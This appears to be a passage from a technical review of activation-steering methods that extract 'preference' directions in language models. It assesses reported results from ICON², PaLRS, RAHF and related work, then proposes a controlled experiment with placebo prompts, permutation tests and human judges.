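| ICON² | 23.2 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 |

ICON² comes first in every column, but most of its gain over the untrained starting point isn't specific to the directions. Self-refinement, which uses no directions, raises Llama3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 12.8 points, while ICON² raises it by 17.6. In the other three columns, ICON² leads self-refinement by 0.8 to 2.6 points. In a smaller experiment with two Qwen2.5 models, the lead was less than 0.4 points, or about three of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

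Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. They took 20,000 instructions from each of four sources, either at random or by their consistency with the directions. They then produced response pairs either by steering or by ranking samples with ArmoRM, and trained Llama3-8B on each combination.

| Source of the instructions | Ranked samples, random | Ranked samples, filtered | Steered pairs, random | Steered pairs, filtered |
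|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 10.4 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Tulu V2 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| ICON² | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 18.0 |

On average, steering adds about two points to the AlpacaEval score and filtering adds one. Replacing Self-Instruct, an older set of model-written instructions, with those from ICON² adds more, about five or six points. The directions are not used to write these instructions, so the largest improvement in the table is not evidence about whether the directions encode preference.

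The filter comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the directions, because it keeps the source of the instructions and the method of producing responses the same. The filter helps in all eight comparisons. But it could help by removing very short or garbled instructions, and a score based on some other direction might do that too. Chen and colleagues don't compare their directions with random ones or with the mean difference, for either filtering or steering.

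ArmoRM's scores for the steered responses give better evidence that the directions matter. The average score was 17.62 with γ at 0.1 and 16.21 with γ at −0.1. Scores were lower with stronger steering, at 16.74 for γ = 0.5 and 14.45 for γ = −0.5, presumably because strong steering damages the text. If steering only caused damage, positive and negative steering would tend to lower the score equally. The gap between them suggests that the directions change something ArmoRM rates, though that could be verbosity or complexity rather than helpfulness.

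Chen and colleagues also trained on responses written under opposed system prompts, but this hardly helped. Llama3-8B rose from 5.6% to 5.9% on AlpacaEval, and Qwen2-7B fell from 10.0% to 9.8%. They attribute this to superficial differences between the prompted responses. Training on steered pairs gave 16.1% for Llama3-8B and 17.2% for Qwen2-7B, the same scores as the version of ICON² that uses only the "general" directions.

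However, a prompt that asks for a bad assistant probably changes the response much more than steering at −0.05 does, and DPO may learn little from pairs that are too easy to tell apart. Small changes to the same superficial features could then make better training data than large ones. Testing this would require prompts and steering that change the responses by similar amounts.

### When "preference" means correctness

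In *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) steer with a direction from labelled responses instead of opposed prompts. In their method, PaLRS, they run the model on 100 pairs of chosen and rejected responses without the questions. They take the mean difference between the chosen and rejected activations, rescale it to the length of the average chosen activation, and steer with it at a single layer.

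PaLRS improved all five models it was tested on, which had between one and eight billion parameters. A direction from mathematics pairs raised scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) by an average of 14%. A direction from programming pairs raised scores on HumanEval (coding tasks) by 22%. These are relative gains, and both correspond to about 7 percentage points. For example, Mistral-7B's 53% gain on HumanEval was a rise from 15% to 23%.

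These tests have right answers, so a judge's taste for polite or well-formatted text can't explain the gains. But for the same reason, they don't measure human preference more broadly. Choices in the mathematics dataset are based on correctness, and the programming dataset is meant to make code more correct. Neither dataset measures what people prefer when two answers are equally correct, or when a correct answer is rude.

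The directions may not represent correctness in a particular subject. For OLMo-7B, the programming direction raised the mathematics score from 75% to 78%, slightly more than the mathematics direction did. Both directions might make the model work more carefully or write in the style of worked solutions. La Cava and Tagarelli don't report results for random vectors, which would help rule out effects that aren't specific to these directions.

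The size of the gains is also uncertain. La Cava and Tagarelli used reduced versions of the benchmarks and reported results for the best combination of random sample of pairs, token position, layer and strength in a grid search. They don't mention choosing these settings on separate questions, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many noisy scores.

On mathematics, PaLRS also beat DPO trained on the same 100 pairs, by 2.6% for OLMo-7B and 20.5% for Mistral-7B. Those percentages imply that DPO barely changed either model's score, which is unsurprising because the DPO settings allow fewer than 40 updates to the model. The comparison therefore shows that steering can work with very little data, but not that it would beat DPO trained on a normal amount.

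### Teaching the preference first

Liu and colleagues also start from labelled pairs, but they train the model to tell good responses from bad before they extract anything. In one version of their method, RAHF, the process has three steps:

1. Train the model to write chosen responses when an instruction asks for preferred text, and rejected responses when it asks for the opposite.
2. Run the same response under both instructions, and subtract the activations token by token.
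3. Train a small adapter that shifts the original model's activations by a multiple of these differences.

A second version of RAHF trains one model on chosen responses and another on rejected ones, then takes the difference between their activations. Neither version reduces the differences to a single direction, so RAHF's results can't show that PC1 captures preference.

On the original AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, RAHF's two versions won 87.4% and 87.0% of comparisons, while DPO won 83.7%. People who compared RAHF's answers with DPO's also favoured RAHF. For the first version, they chose RAHF in 41% of comparisons and DPO in 21%, and called the other 38% ties.

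To test whether the initial training on preference data mattered, Liu and colleagues compared RAHF with a method from Zou and colleagues that contrasts activations without that training. Zou and colleagues' method scored lower on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. This ablation is directly relevant to ICON², which also relies on how the model already interprets its prompts. In RAHF, training links the two instructions to the preference labels, so the activation differences can contain information that the words alone don't provide.

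The ablation means that RAHF's success is poor evidence for ICON²'s extraction. RAHF may work well because the model has just learned the preference, rather than because it already had a preference direction. The ablation doesn't show that directions extracted without labels are useless, since the version with labels has more information.

### When two judges disagree

Wedgwood and colleagues test steering with a general preference direction more directly. They compare DSPA, which changes different sparse autoencoder features for different requests, with a fixed dense direction derived from chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o scores the MT-Bench answers out of ten, and Llama-3-70B judges the AlpacaEval answers. Each score is an average over three runs.

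| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Dense direction | DSPA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MT-Bench | 3.91 | 4.32 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AlpacaEval | 17.54 | 16.94 | 19.30 | 15.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MT-Bench | 4.39 | 4.36 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 21.12 | 18.88 | 20.00 | 17.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 4.12 | 4.48 | 4.86 | 5.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 13.47 | 12.95 | 17.83 | 24.60 |

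The dense direction raised the MT-Bench score for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B and made almost no difference for the third model. It lowered the AlpacaEval score for all three, although some of the differences are small. If better scores prove that a direction encodes preference, then for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B this direction passes on MT-Bench and fails on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks use different requests and different judges, and either could explain the disagreement.

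More pairs didn't reliably improve the direction. Gemma-2-9B scored 4.47 on MT-Bench and 20.62 on AlpacaEval when steered with a direction from 250 pairs, better than with the full dataset of about 61,000. Qwen3-8B also did better on both benchmarks with 250 pairs. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results.

Wedgwood and colleagues don't make clear whether their dense direction is PC1 or a mean difference. They cite Zou and colleagues for it, and describe that family of methods as using either. Their settings list 16 directions, which would fit principal components better than a mean difference, but they don't explain how they calculate or combine the directions. They also steer the Gemma models at a late layer, while Chen and colleagues got their best results from middle layers. The comparison casts doubt on whether one fixed direction will reliably improve responses,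 but for these reasons it isn't a test of PC1 as ICON² uses it.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a reliable gain might not identify the direction responsible for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every possible token a score. For a small steering strength α, the effect of a vector v on these scores is approximately

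new scores ≈ old scores + α J v

where J is a matrix that describes how each score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. If the later layers ignore some vector n, then Jn = 0 and

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Steering with v + n therefore gives the same output as steering with v. For example, suppose activations have two entries and the later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is about 0.2, so we cannot determine from the output which one is "the" direction for a property.

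The argument is sound if such a vector n exists, but J changes from request to request, so n may have no effect on the later layers for one request and change their output for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the same vectors have no effect for every request, but their proof doesn't establish this. They estimate that most of the activation space has no effect on meaning, but they measure how activations vary over 200 prompts rather than which changes affect the later layers. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions around their average, so most of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused regardless. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between how activations vary and what affects the later layers.

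Their experiments compare steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they use 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to calculate both the mean difference in activations and PC1 of the activations themselves. ICON² instead uses PC1 of the differences. Classifiers then rate how strongly the steered text shows the trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the two sets of ratings using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as negligible.

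| Trait | Cosine, Llama | d, Llama | Cosine, Qwen | d, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

The cosines range from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the ratings are similar in every row. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the effects statistically equivalent and conclude that changing a model's behaviour doesn't show which direction represents a trait. But two of the ten values of d are slightly above their threshold for equivalence. The other eight are less certain than they look, because the margin of error for d would be about ±0.28 with 100 independent responses per vector, the number of prompts in a related test.

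### Weak effects and coarse measures

A more serious objection is that two vectors will look equivalent if neither has much effect. If the mean difference raises formality by 1.5 standard deviations compared with no steering and PC1 raises it by 1.4, the similarity is informative, but if both raise it by only 0.1, it is almost no evidence about what the vectors represent. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift the model's behaviour and plot the ratings at several strengths, but they don't report effect sizes for steering against no steering.

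The sentiment result in Llama suggests that the steering effects may be weak. PC1 has a cosine of −0.54 with the mean difference, so it points partly in the opposite direction. If the two vectors are equally long and have the same strong effect, the rest of PC1 must both cancel the effect of this opposing part and supply the whole effect. Under the linear approximation, it would have to be about 1.8 times as effective as the mean difference per unit of length. It seems more likely that neither vector changed the sentiment ratings much. The sign of PC1 is also arbitrary, and reversing a vector with a strong effect should roughly reverse that effect.

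The classifiers may also miss real changes in the text. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far the next-token scores moved. The scores moved 54% to 105% as much as they had under steering, whereas they would have barely changed if the later layers ignored the random vector. Some of this movement may not matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the extra vector has no effect.

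Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the test differently because they compare this movement with the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one. The first change was only 47% to 73% as large as the second. But adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing a steering vector of length L with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by √2 × L. If the later layers responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 71%. Qwen's ratios are close to this, between 67% and 73%.

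They also found clear differences when they added a perpendicular vector and used prompts like those from the extraction, with d about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' ratings. But d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone should make d smaller.

The experiments therefore don't establish that these vectors are interchangeable. Still, different vectors can plausibly have similar effects. In Braun's comparison of seven prompt types, quite different directions for the same behaviour steered about equally well. So even if steering caused all of the improvement in ICON², better responses wouldn't show that PC1 is the model's representation of preference. Another vector might work just as well, and only part of PC1 might be causing the improvement.

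### What the judge rewards

Steering can show that a direction causally affects the text, but whether the new text counts as better depends on the judge. Wedgwood and colleagues note that model judges are known to favour longer answers and particular styles. They consider this a concern for their own method because it edits conversational features.

Longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains from ICON². Llama3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 17.6 points with adjustment for answer length and 13.3 points without it. If the model had won mainly by writing longer answers, the adjustment should have reduced the gain. But the adjustment doesn't correct for tone, confidence or layout, which the long "general" prompts could easily affect.

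The choice of steering strength could also bias the results towards outputs the judge rates highly. Chen and colleagues used ArmoRM to choose the strength, and five of ArmoRM's 19 criteria come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the final models. A style that both versions of GPT-4 rate highly could therefore raise the score at both stages, whether or not people like it.

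The human evaluation of RAHF suggests that this concern has limits. People broadly agreed with GPT-4 about which method was better, but they called more of the comparisons ties, so some of the differences that lead GPT-4 to pick a winner may matter little to people. For ICON², GPT-4 Turbo judged all the benchmark answers, so the win rates can't show how often people would see a difference or which answer they would choose.

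## A test that could separate preference from prompt features

A direction extracted from opposed prompts could get good scores from a judge for three reasons. It may encode preference, meaning the qualities for which people choose one response over another. It may encode the incidental wording of the particular prompts, such as the word "helpless". Or it may encode style, such as a warm tone or a long answer, which many differently worded prompts would also produce.

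The four-step experiment below is a proposal, and no one has reported running it. It combines controls that researchers have used separately and applies them to one criterion, helpfulness, in a model such as Llama3-8B. The researchers would fix the layers, the token position and the rule for choosing each direction's sign before seeing any results. They would compute every direction in three ways (mean difference, uncentred PC1 and centred PC1), because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they centred their difference vectors.

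### Step 1: Cross the prompts with the instructions

A crossed design uses every combination of several prompt pairs and several feature datasets. Suppose twelve people each write one pair of helpfulness prompts without seeing anyone else's. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses prompts that give a behaviour an occasion to appear without naming it. Half of the writers could similarly avoid every form of the word "help". One such pair might be "Make sure the user can finish the task" and "Make sure the user can't finish the task".

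The researchers then choose six feature datasets, including some that ICON² left out, such as dangerous requests and requests for personal advice. From each dataset they draw two non-overlapping samples of 500 instructions. This gives 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 directions per layer for each method of computing them. Extracting them takes 144,000 model runs, or about 39 hours of processor time at the speed of the ICON² extraction.

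Four average cosines are enough to divide up the variation. The numbers here are invented, and every comparison is between directions from different samples.

| Directions compared | Average cosine (invented) |
|---|---|
| Same prompts, same dataset | 0.99 |
| Same prompts, different datasets | 0.96 |
| Different prompts, same dataset | 0.43 |
| Different prompts, different datasets | 0.41 |

Each direction has a squared length of 1. If the effects of prompts and datasets are independent, that length splits into five parts:

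- common to all directions: 0.41
- specific to the prompt pair: 0.96 − 0.41 = 0.55
- specific to the dataset: 0.43 − 0.41 = 0.02
- specific to the combination of prompts and dataset: 0.99 − 0.96 − 0.43 + 0.41 = 0.01
- sampling error: 1 − 0.99 = 0.01

When a direction is extracted with one writer's prompts, more than half of its squared length is specific to those prompts. A researcher who changed only the dataset would miss this, because the cosine would still be 0.96 and the extraction would seem robust. The prompt-specific part contains the shift caused by wording, while any shift caused by preference should be in the part common to all prompts. The direction from a single prompt pair has a cosine of √0.41, or 0.64, with the common direction. Averaging the directions from all 144 pairs raises this cosine to about 0.94.

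The twelve prompt pairs give 66 comparisons between writers, but these aren't independent because each pair appears in eleven of them. The researchers should therefore estimate the margin of error by resampling whole prompt pairs instead of single cosines. They should also score a fixed set of responses with each direction and repeat the calculation using the correlations between those scores, since two directions with a low cosine can still rank responses in nearly the same way.

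A large common part would be evidence against the wording explanation but not the style explanation. If all twelve writers associate good assistants with warmth, the common part will include that association too.

### Step 2: Add placebo prompts

A placebo pair is two prompts that ask for the same quality but differ in wording, tone or length. The researchers apply the same extraction to placebo pairs as to genuine pairs, using the same requests.

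| What differs | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual word | "You are a helpful assistant to busy people." | "You are a helpful assistant to helpless people." |
| Tone of the prompt | "Please be a helpful assistant. Thank you." | "Be a helpful assistant. No excuses." |
| Length of the prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | The same sentence, then two more that repeat it in other words |
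| Style of the answer | "Give a helpful answer in a warm tone." | "Give a helpful answer in a cold tone." |

The answer-style placebos test the style explanation, and the other placebos test the wording explanation. The test measures overlap, which is the share of the genuine direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the placebo directions. Twenty random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give an overlap of about 0.5%. Real contrasts will overlap more than that because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a fairer baseline is the overlap with unrelated contrasts, such as between a prompt that sets the conversation in summer and one that sets it in winter.

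Style and quality can also be crossed within the prompts. Let HW be the activation under a prompt that asks for a helpful answer in a warm tone, and let HC, UW and UC be the activations for helpful and cold, unhelpful and warm, and unhelpful and cold. Then

HW − UC = Q + T

Q = ½[(HW − UW) + (HC − UC)]

T = ½[(HW − HC) + (UW − UC)]

Q is the effect of asking for help with tone held constant, and T is the effect of tone with helpfulness held constant. If people usually write warm positive prompts and cold negative ones, the difference vectors between those prompts resemble Q + T. The researchers can compare the genuine direction with Q and T separately.

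Zheng and colleagues apply the same idea to texts. For each value, such as benevolence, they have a language model write two responses to one scenario, one that expresses the value and one that avoids or opposes it, keeping the facts and surface form as similar as possible. They call these pairs context-controlled and credit the method to earlier work on steering values. Helpful and unhelpful answers written this way would give a direction that can't depend on the words of a system prompt, because there is none. If that direction agreed with the one from prompts, that would be good evidence that the prompts' wording doesn't explain the result. The direction could still reflect the habits of the model that writes the texts, and some qualities are hard to vary without changing the surface form, since an answer that leaves out a necessary step is both less helpful and shorter.

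*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered study of small code models that repair their own errors, compared a prompt containing learned content with a placebo prompt. On a screening measure, the placebo had 12 successes and the learned content had 10. When the model's weights were changed instead, the placebo had 10 and the learned content had 8. The study doesn't conclude that the two are equivalent, because it didn't test for equivalence and each comparison rested on only six to eight cases in which they differed. Researchers testing a preference direction should decide in advance how small a difference they would treat as none.

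A placebo pair works only if both prompts ask for answers of the same quality. The researchers can check this by having people compare answers written under the two prompts. If people prefer the answers from one prompt, the pair isn't a placebo for preference, even if its author meant it to be. Placebos also can't rule out an incidental feature that nobody thought to vary.

### Why shuffling the labels can't replace placebos

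A permutation test looks like a cheaper control. It shuffles the labels many times, repeats the calculation each time, and counts how often a shuffled result is at least as large as the real one. With B shuffles, of which k match or beat the real result,

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to both parts keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

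To apply the test to the extraction, the researchers would swap "positive" and "negative" for a random half of the requests. But a swap only reverses that request's difference vector, which doesn't affect uncentred PC1, so every shuffle reproduces the original direction. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent 75 social roles, notes the related limitation that permuting its labels doesn't change the variance along PC1, because PCA doesn't use them.

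Shuffling the labels does change the mean difference, because most of it cancels. But the test then shows only that the two prompts affect the activations consistently, which is hardly in doubt. A placebo pair of prompts about busy and helpless people would probably pass too. Permutation tests are more useful in the next step, where the labels are people's choices.

### Step 3: Predict choices on matched pairs

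Researchers would run the model without a system prompt on pairs of responses that people have already compared, and predict that people chose the response further along the direction. PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices from two different populations. The researchers should report accuracy on each dataset separately, since a direction that fits one can be much less accurate on the other.

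To test whether length and format explain the predictions, they keep only pairs in which the responses differ by at most 5% in length and use the same layout, including lists and headings. They report the accuracy on these matched pairs and on an unmatched sample. Five comparisons help to interpret the result:

- Length alone should get about 50% on the matched pairs. If it does better, the matching has failed.
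- The mean difference from the same prompts shows whether PC1 adds anything.
- A supervised probe, trained on human choices about other requests, estimates how much a linear method can learn from these activations.
- Random directions show what happens with no information about helpfulness.
- Placebo directions from step 2 show how far wording and style can get.

The supervised probe needs a control because a flexible probe can learn almost anything from enough labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

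| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the network probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer of the language model than on the second, but 5.4 points less selective.

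For preference, the memorised feature could be the chatbot that wrote each response. Suppose the responses come from 20 chatbots. Researchers could rank the chatbots at random and label the response from the higher-ranked one in each pair as "chosen". A probe that does well on this task can recognise chatbots, so part of its success on real choices may come from learning which chatbots people liked.

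Critics have questioned how to interpret such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed tag rewards pure memorisation and makes the task unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on a control task and was the least selective of the probes tested, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a model's representations can't already contain what the random task requires.

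A probe that detects clear layout could also be highly selective, as long as layout predicts people's choices. High selectivity therefore wouldn't establish that the representation encodes preference, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. PC1 from opposed prompts is computed without people's choices, so it can't memorise them. The control task shows how far to trust the supervised probe as a benchmark, but it doesn't test PC1.

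The permutation test can account for known influences by shuffling labels only among examples that share them. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles labels only among words of equal length, so any effect of word length remains in the shuffled data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same for position in a chain of reasoning. For preference pairs, researchers would present the responses as A and B in random order, then shuffle the human choices only among pairs with the same two chatbots and a similar difference in length. If accuracy is higher with the real choices than with the shuffled ones, neither length nor the chatbot's identity can fully explain it.

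This test is valid only if the shuffled labels are exchangeable, meaning that every shuffled arrangement would be as likely as the real one if the direction had no link to preference. *Excess Separability* (2026) states this condition for its own probes. Choices by the same person may break the condition, so the analysis should keep each person's choices together.

Each shuffle must also repeat any selection the researchers made. With 1,000 pairs, the accuracy of an unrelated direction varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of 32 independent layers would reach about 53% by luck. To account for this, the researchers would either take the most accurate layer in every shuffle or fix the layer beforehand. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) handles a similar problem by comparing its largest observed difference, 31.55, with the largest difference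 in each of 200 shuffles, which averaged 1.43.

Another check is to rerun the whole method on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends in general. Such a network has learned nothing about helpful answers, so if its directions predicted human choices as well as the trained network's, simple properties of the text would be enough to explain the accuracy.

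These controls don't cover features that the researchers didn't match. For example, a direction that represents confident phrasing could pass every test in this step if people tend to choose confident answers. Matching also narrows the question, because people may want a list where one is useful, and the matched pairs exclude that part of their preference.

### Step 4: Steer, with people as judges

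In the last step, the researchers steer answers to new requests and have people compare them. The most informative comparison is between an answer steered with the genuine direction and one steered with a placebo direction. The raters see both answers in random order and don't know how either was produced. A judge model rates the same pairs.

All directions should be scaled to the same length, and each should get an equal search for its best strength on a separate set of requests. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found an apparent increase in steerability with model size when it used unscaled vectors and an arbitrary strength. After it corrected both, steering still worked at every size but showed no detectable trend. Using a single strength for every direction can also hide a real effect. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that a poor result may mean either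 that the direction is weak or that its useful strength lies outside the range tested. The researchers should therefore report results over the full range of strengths, both positive and negative.

Random directions are a useful additional control, but testing only one isn't enough. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left the main score at about 3.22, while a direction for analogies raised it to 3.94. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the outcome labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, though the direction being tested still differed from it by 18 to 34 points. *GEMS* (2026) tested random vectors under 18 conditions and found that the share of positive shifts ranged from 10% to 76%, with an average of about 48%. A researcher who drew one of the extremes could badly misjudge the effect of steering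 in a random direction.

Purely random vectors may also be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two more demanding controls, a random direction drawn to match the natural variation of the activations and a direction produced by the full fitting procedure with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label control was stricter. Shuffling doesn't work for uncentred PC1, but placebo prompts serve the same purpose because their directions are produced by the same procedure as the genuine one.

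Judge models are less expensive than human raters, so they can screen many directions. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 steered responses at γ = 0.1, the average ArmoRM score varied with a standard deviation of 0.042. The scores at their chosen positive and negative strengths differ by about 0.46, so 100 responses per direction would be enough to detect an effect of that size. Human raters would need to make about 780 independent comparisons without ties to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% power at the usual 5% level, so they might compare only the genuine direction with the best few placebos.

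To separate style from substance, the raters could judge some pairs of answers twice, once as the model wrote them and once after an editor has given both answers the same layout and tone. They could also judge a sample after checking the facts. Editing may accidentally change the content, and any remaining preference could still come from stylistic differences the editor missed. Steering also can't show that the direction is the only one with this effect.

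### Predicted outcomes

| Step | If the direction encodes preference | If it encodes wording | If it encodes style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crossed design | Large common part | Large part specific to the prompt pair, little in common | Large common part |
| 2. Placebo prompts | Little overlap with placebos; close to Q | High overlap with placebos for words, tone or length of the prompt | High overlap with placebos for answer style; close to T |
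| 3. Human choices | Beats placebo and random directions on matched pairs in each population | About 50%, like random directions | Above 50% on unmatched pairs, near 50% on matched ones |
| 4. Steering | People prefer the answers to placebo-steered ones, even after editing and fact-checking | No advantage over placebo directions | Judges or people prefer the answers until editing makes the style equal |

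A mixed result is more likely than a pure one. If the average over twelve prompt pairs predicts choices well and the direction from a single pair doesn't, a method such as ICON² could improve by using more prompts. If the mean difference passes and centred PC1 fails, the problem is how the direction is calculated. A direction could also predict choices in step 3 but have no effect in step 4. The model would then represent something related to preference, but adding the direction wouldn't make it write better answers.

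The predictions for preference assume that people agree enough for one direction to represent their choices. When Zheng and colleagues had two people compare pairs of responses to 100 scenarios for how well they reflected plural values, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.427 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If the two options were equally popular and ties weren't allowed, that kappa would mean the two people agreed 71% of the time. By the rough estimate used earlier for the MT-Bench judges, each person would match the majority view about 83% of the time, so a direction that always matched the majority would still get about one in six of that person's choices wrong.

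Researchers can distinguish disagreement between populations from a faulty direction by having several people from each population judge every pair in a subset of the data. They can then compare the direction's errors on pairs where people largely agree with its errors on pairs where they are divided. If one population consistently prefers frank criticism and another prefers gentle encouragement, no single ranking will match both. The experiment can detect such a split, but not determine whose choices should define "better".
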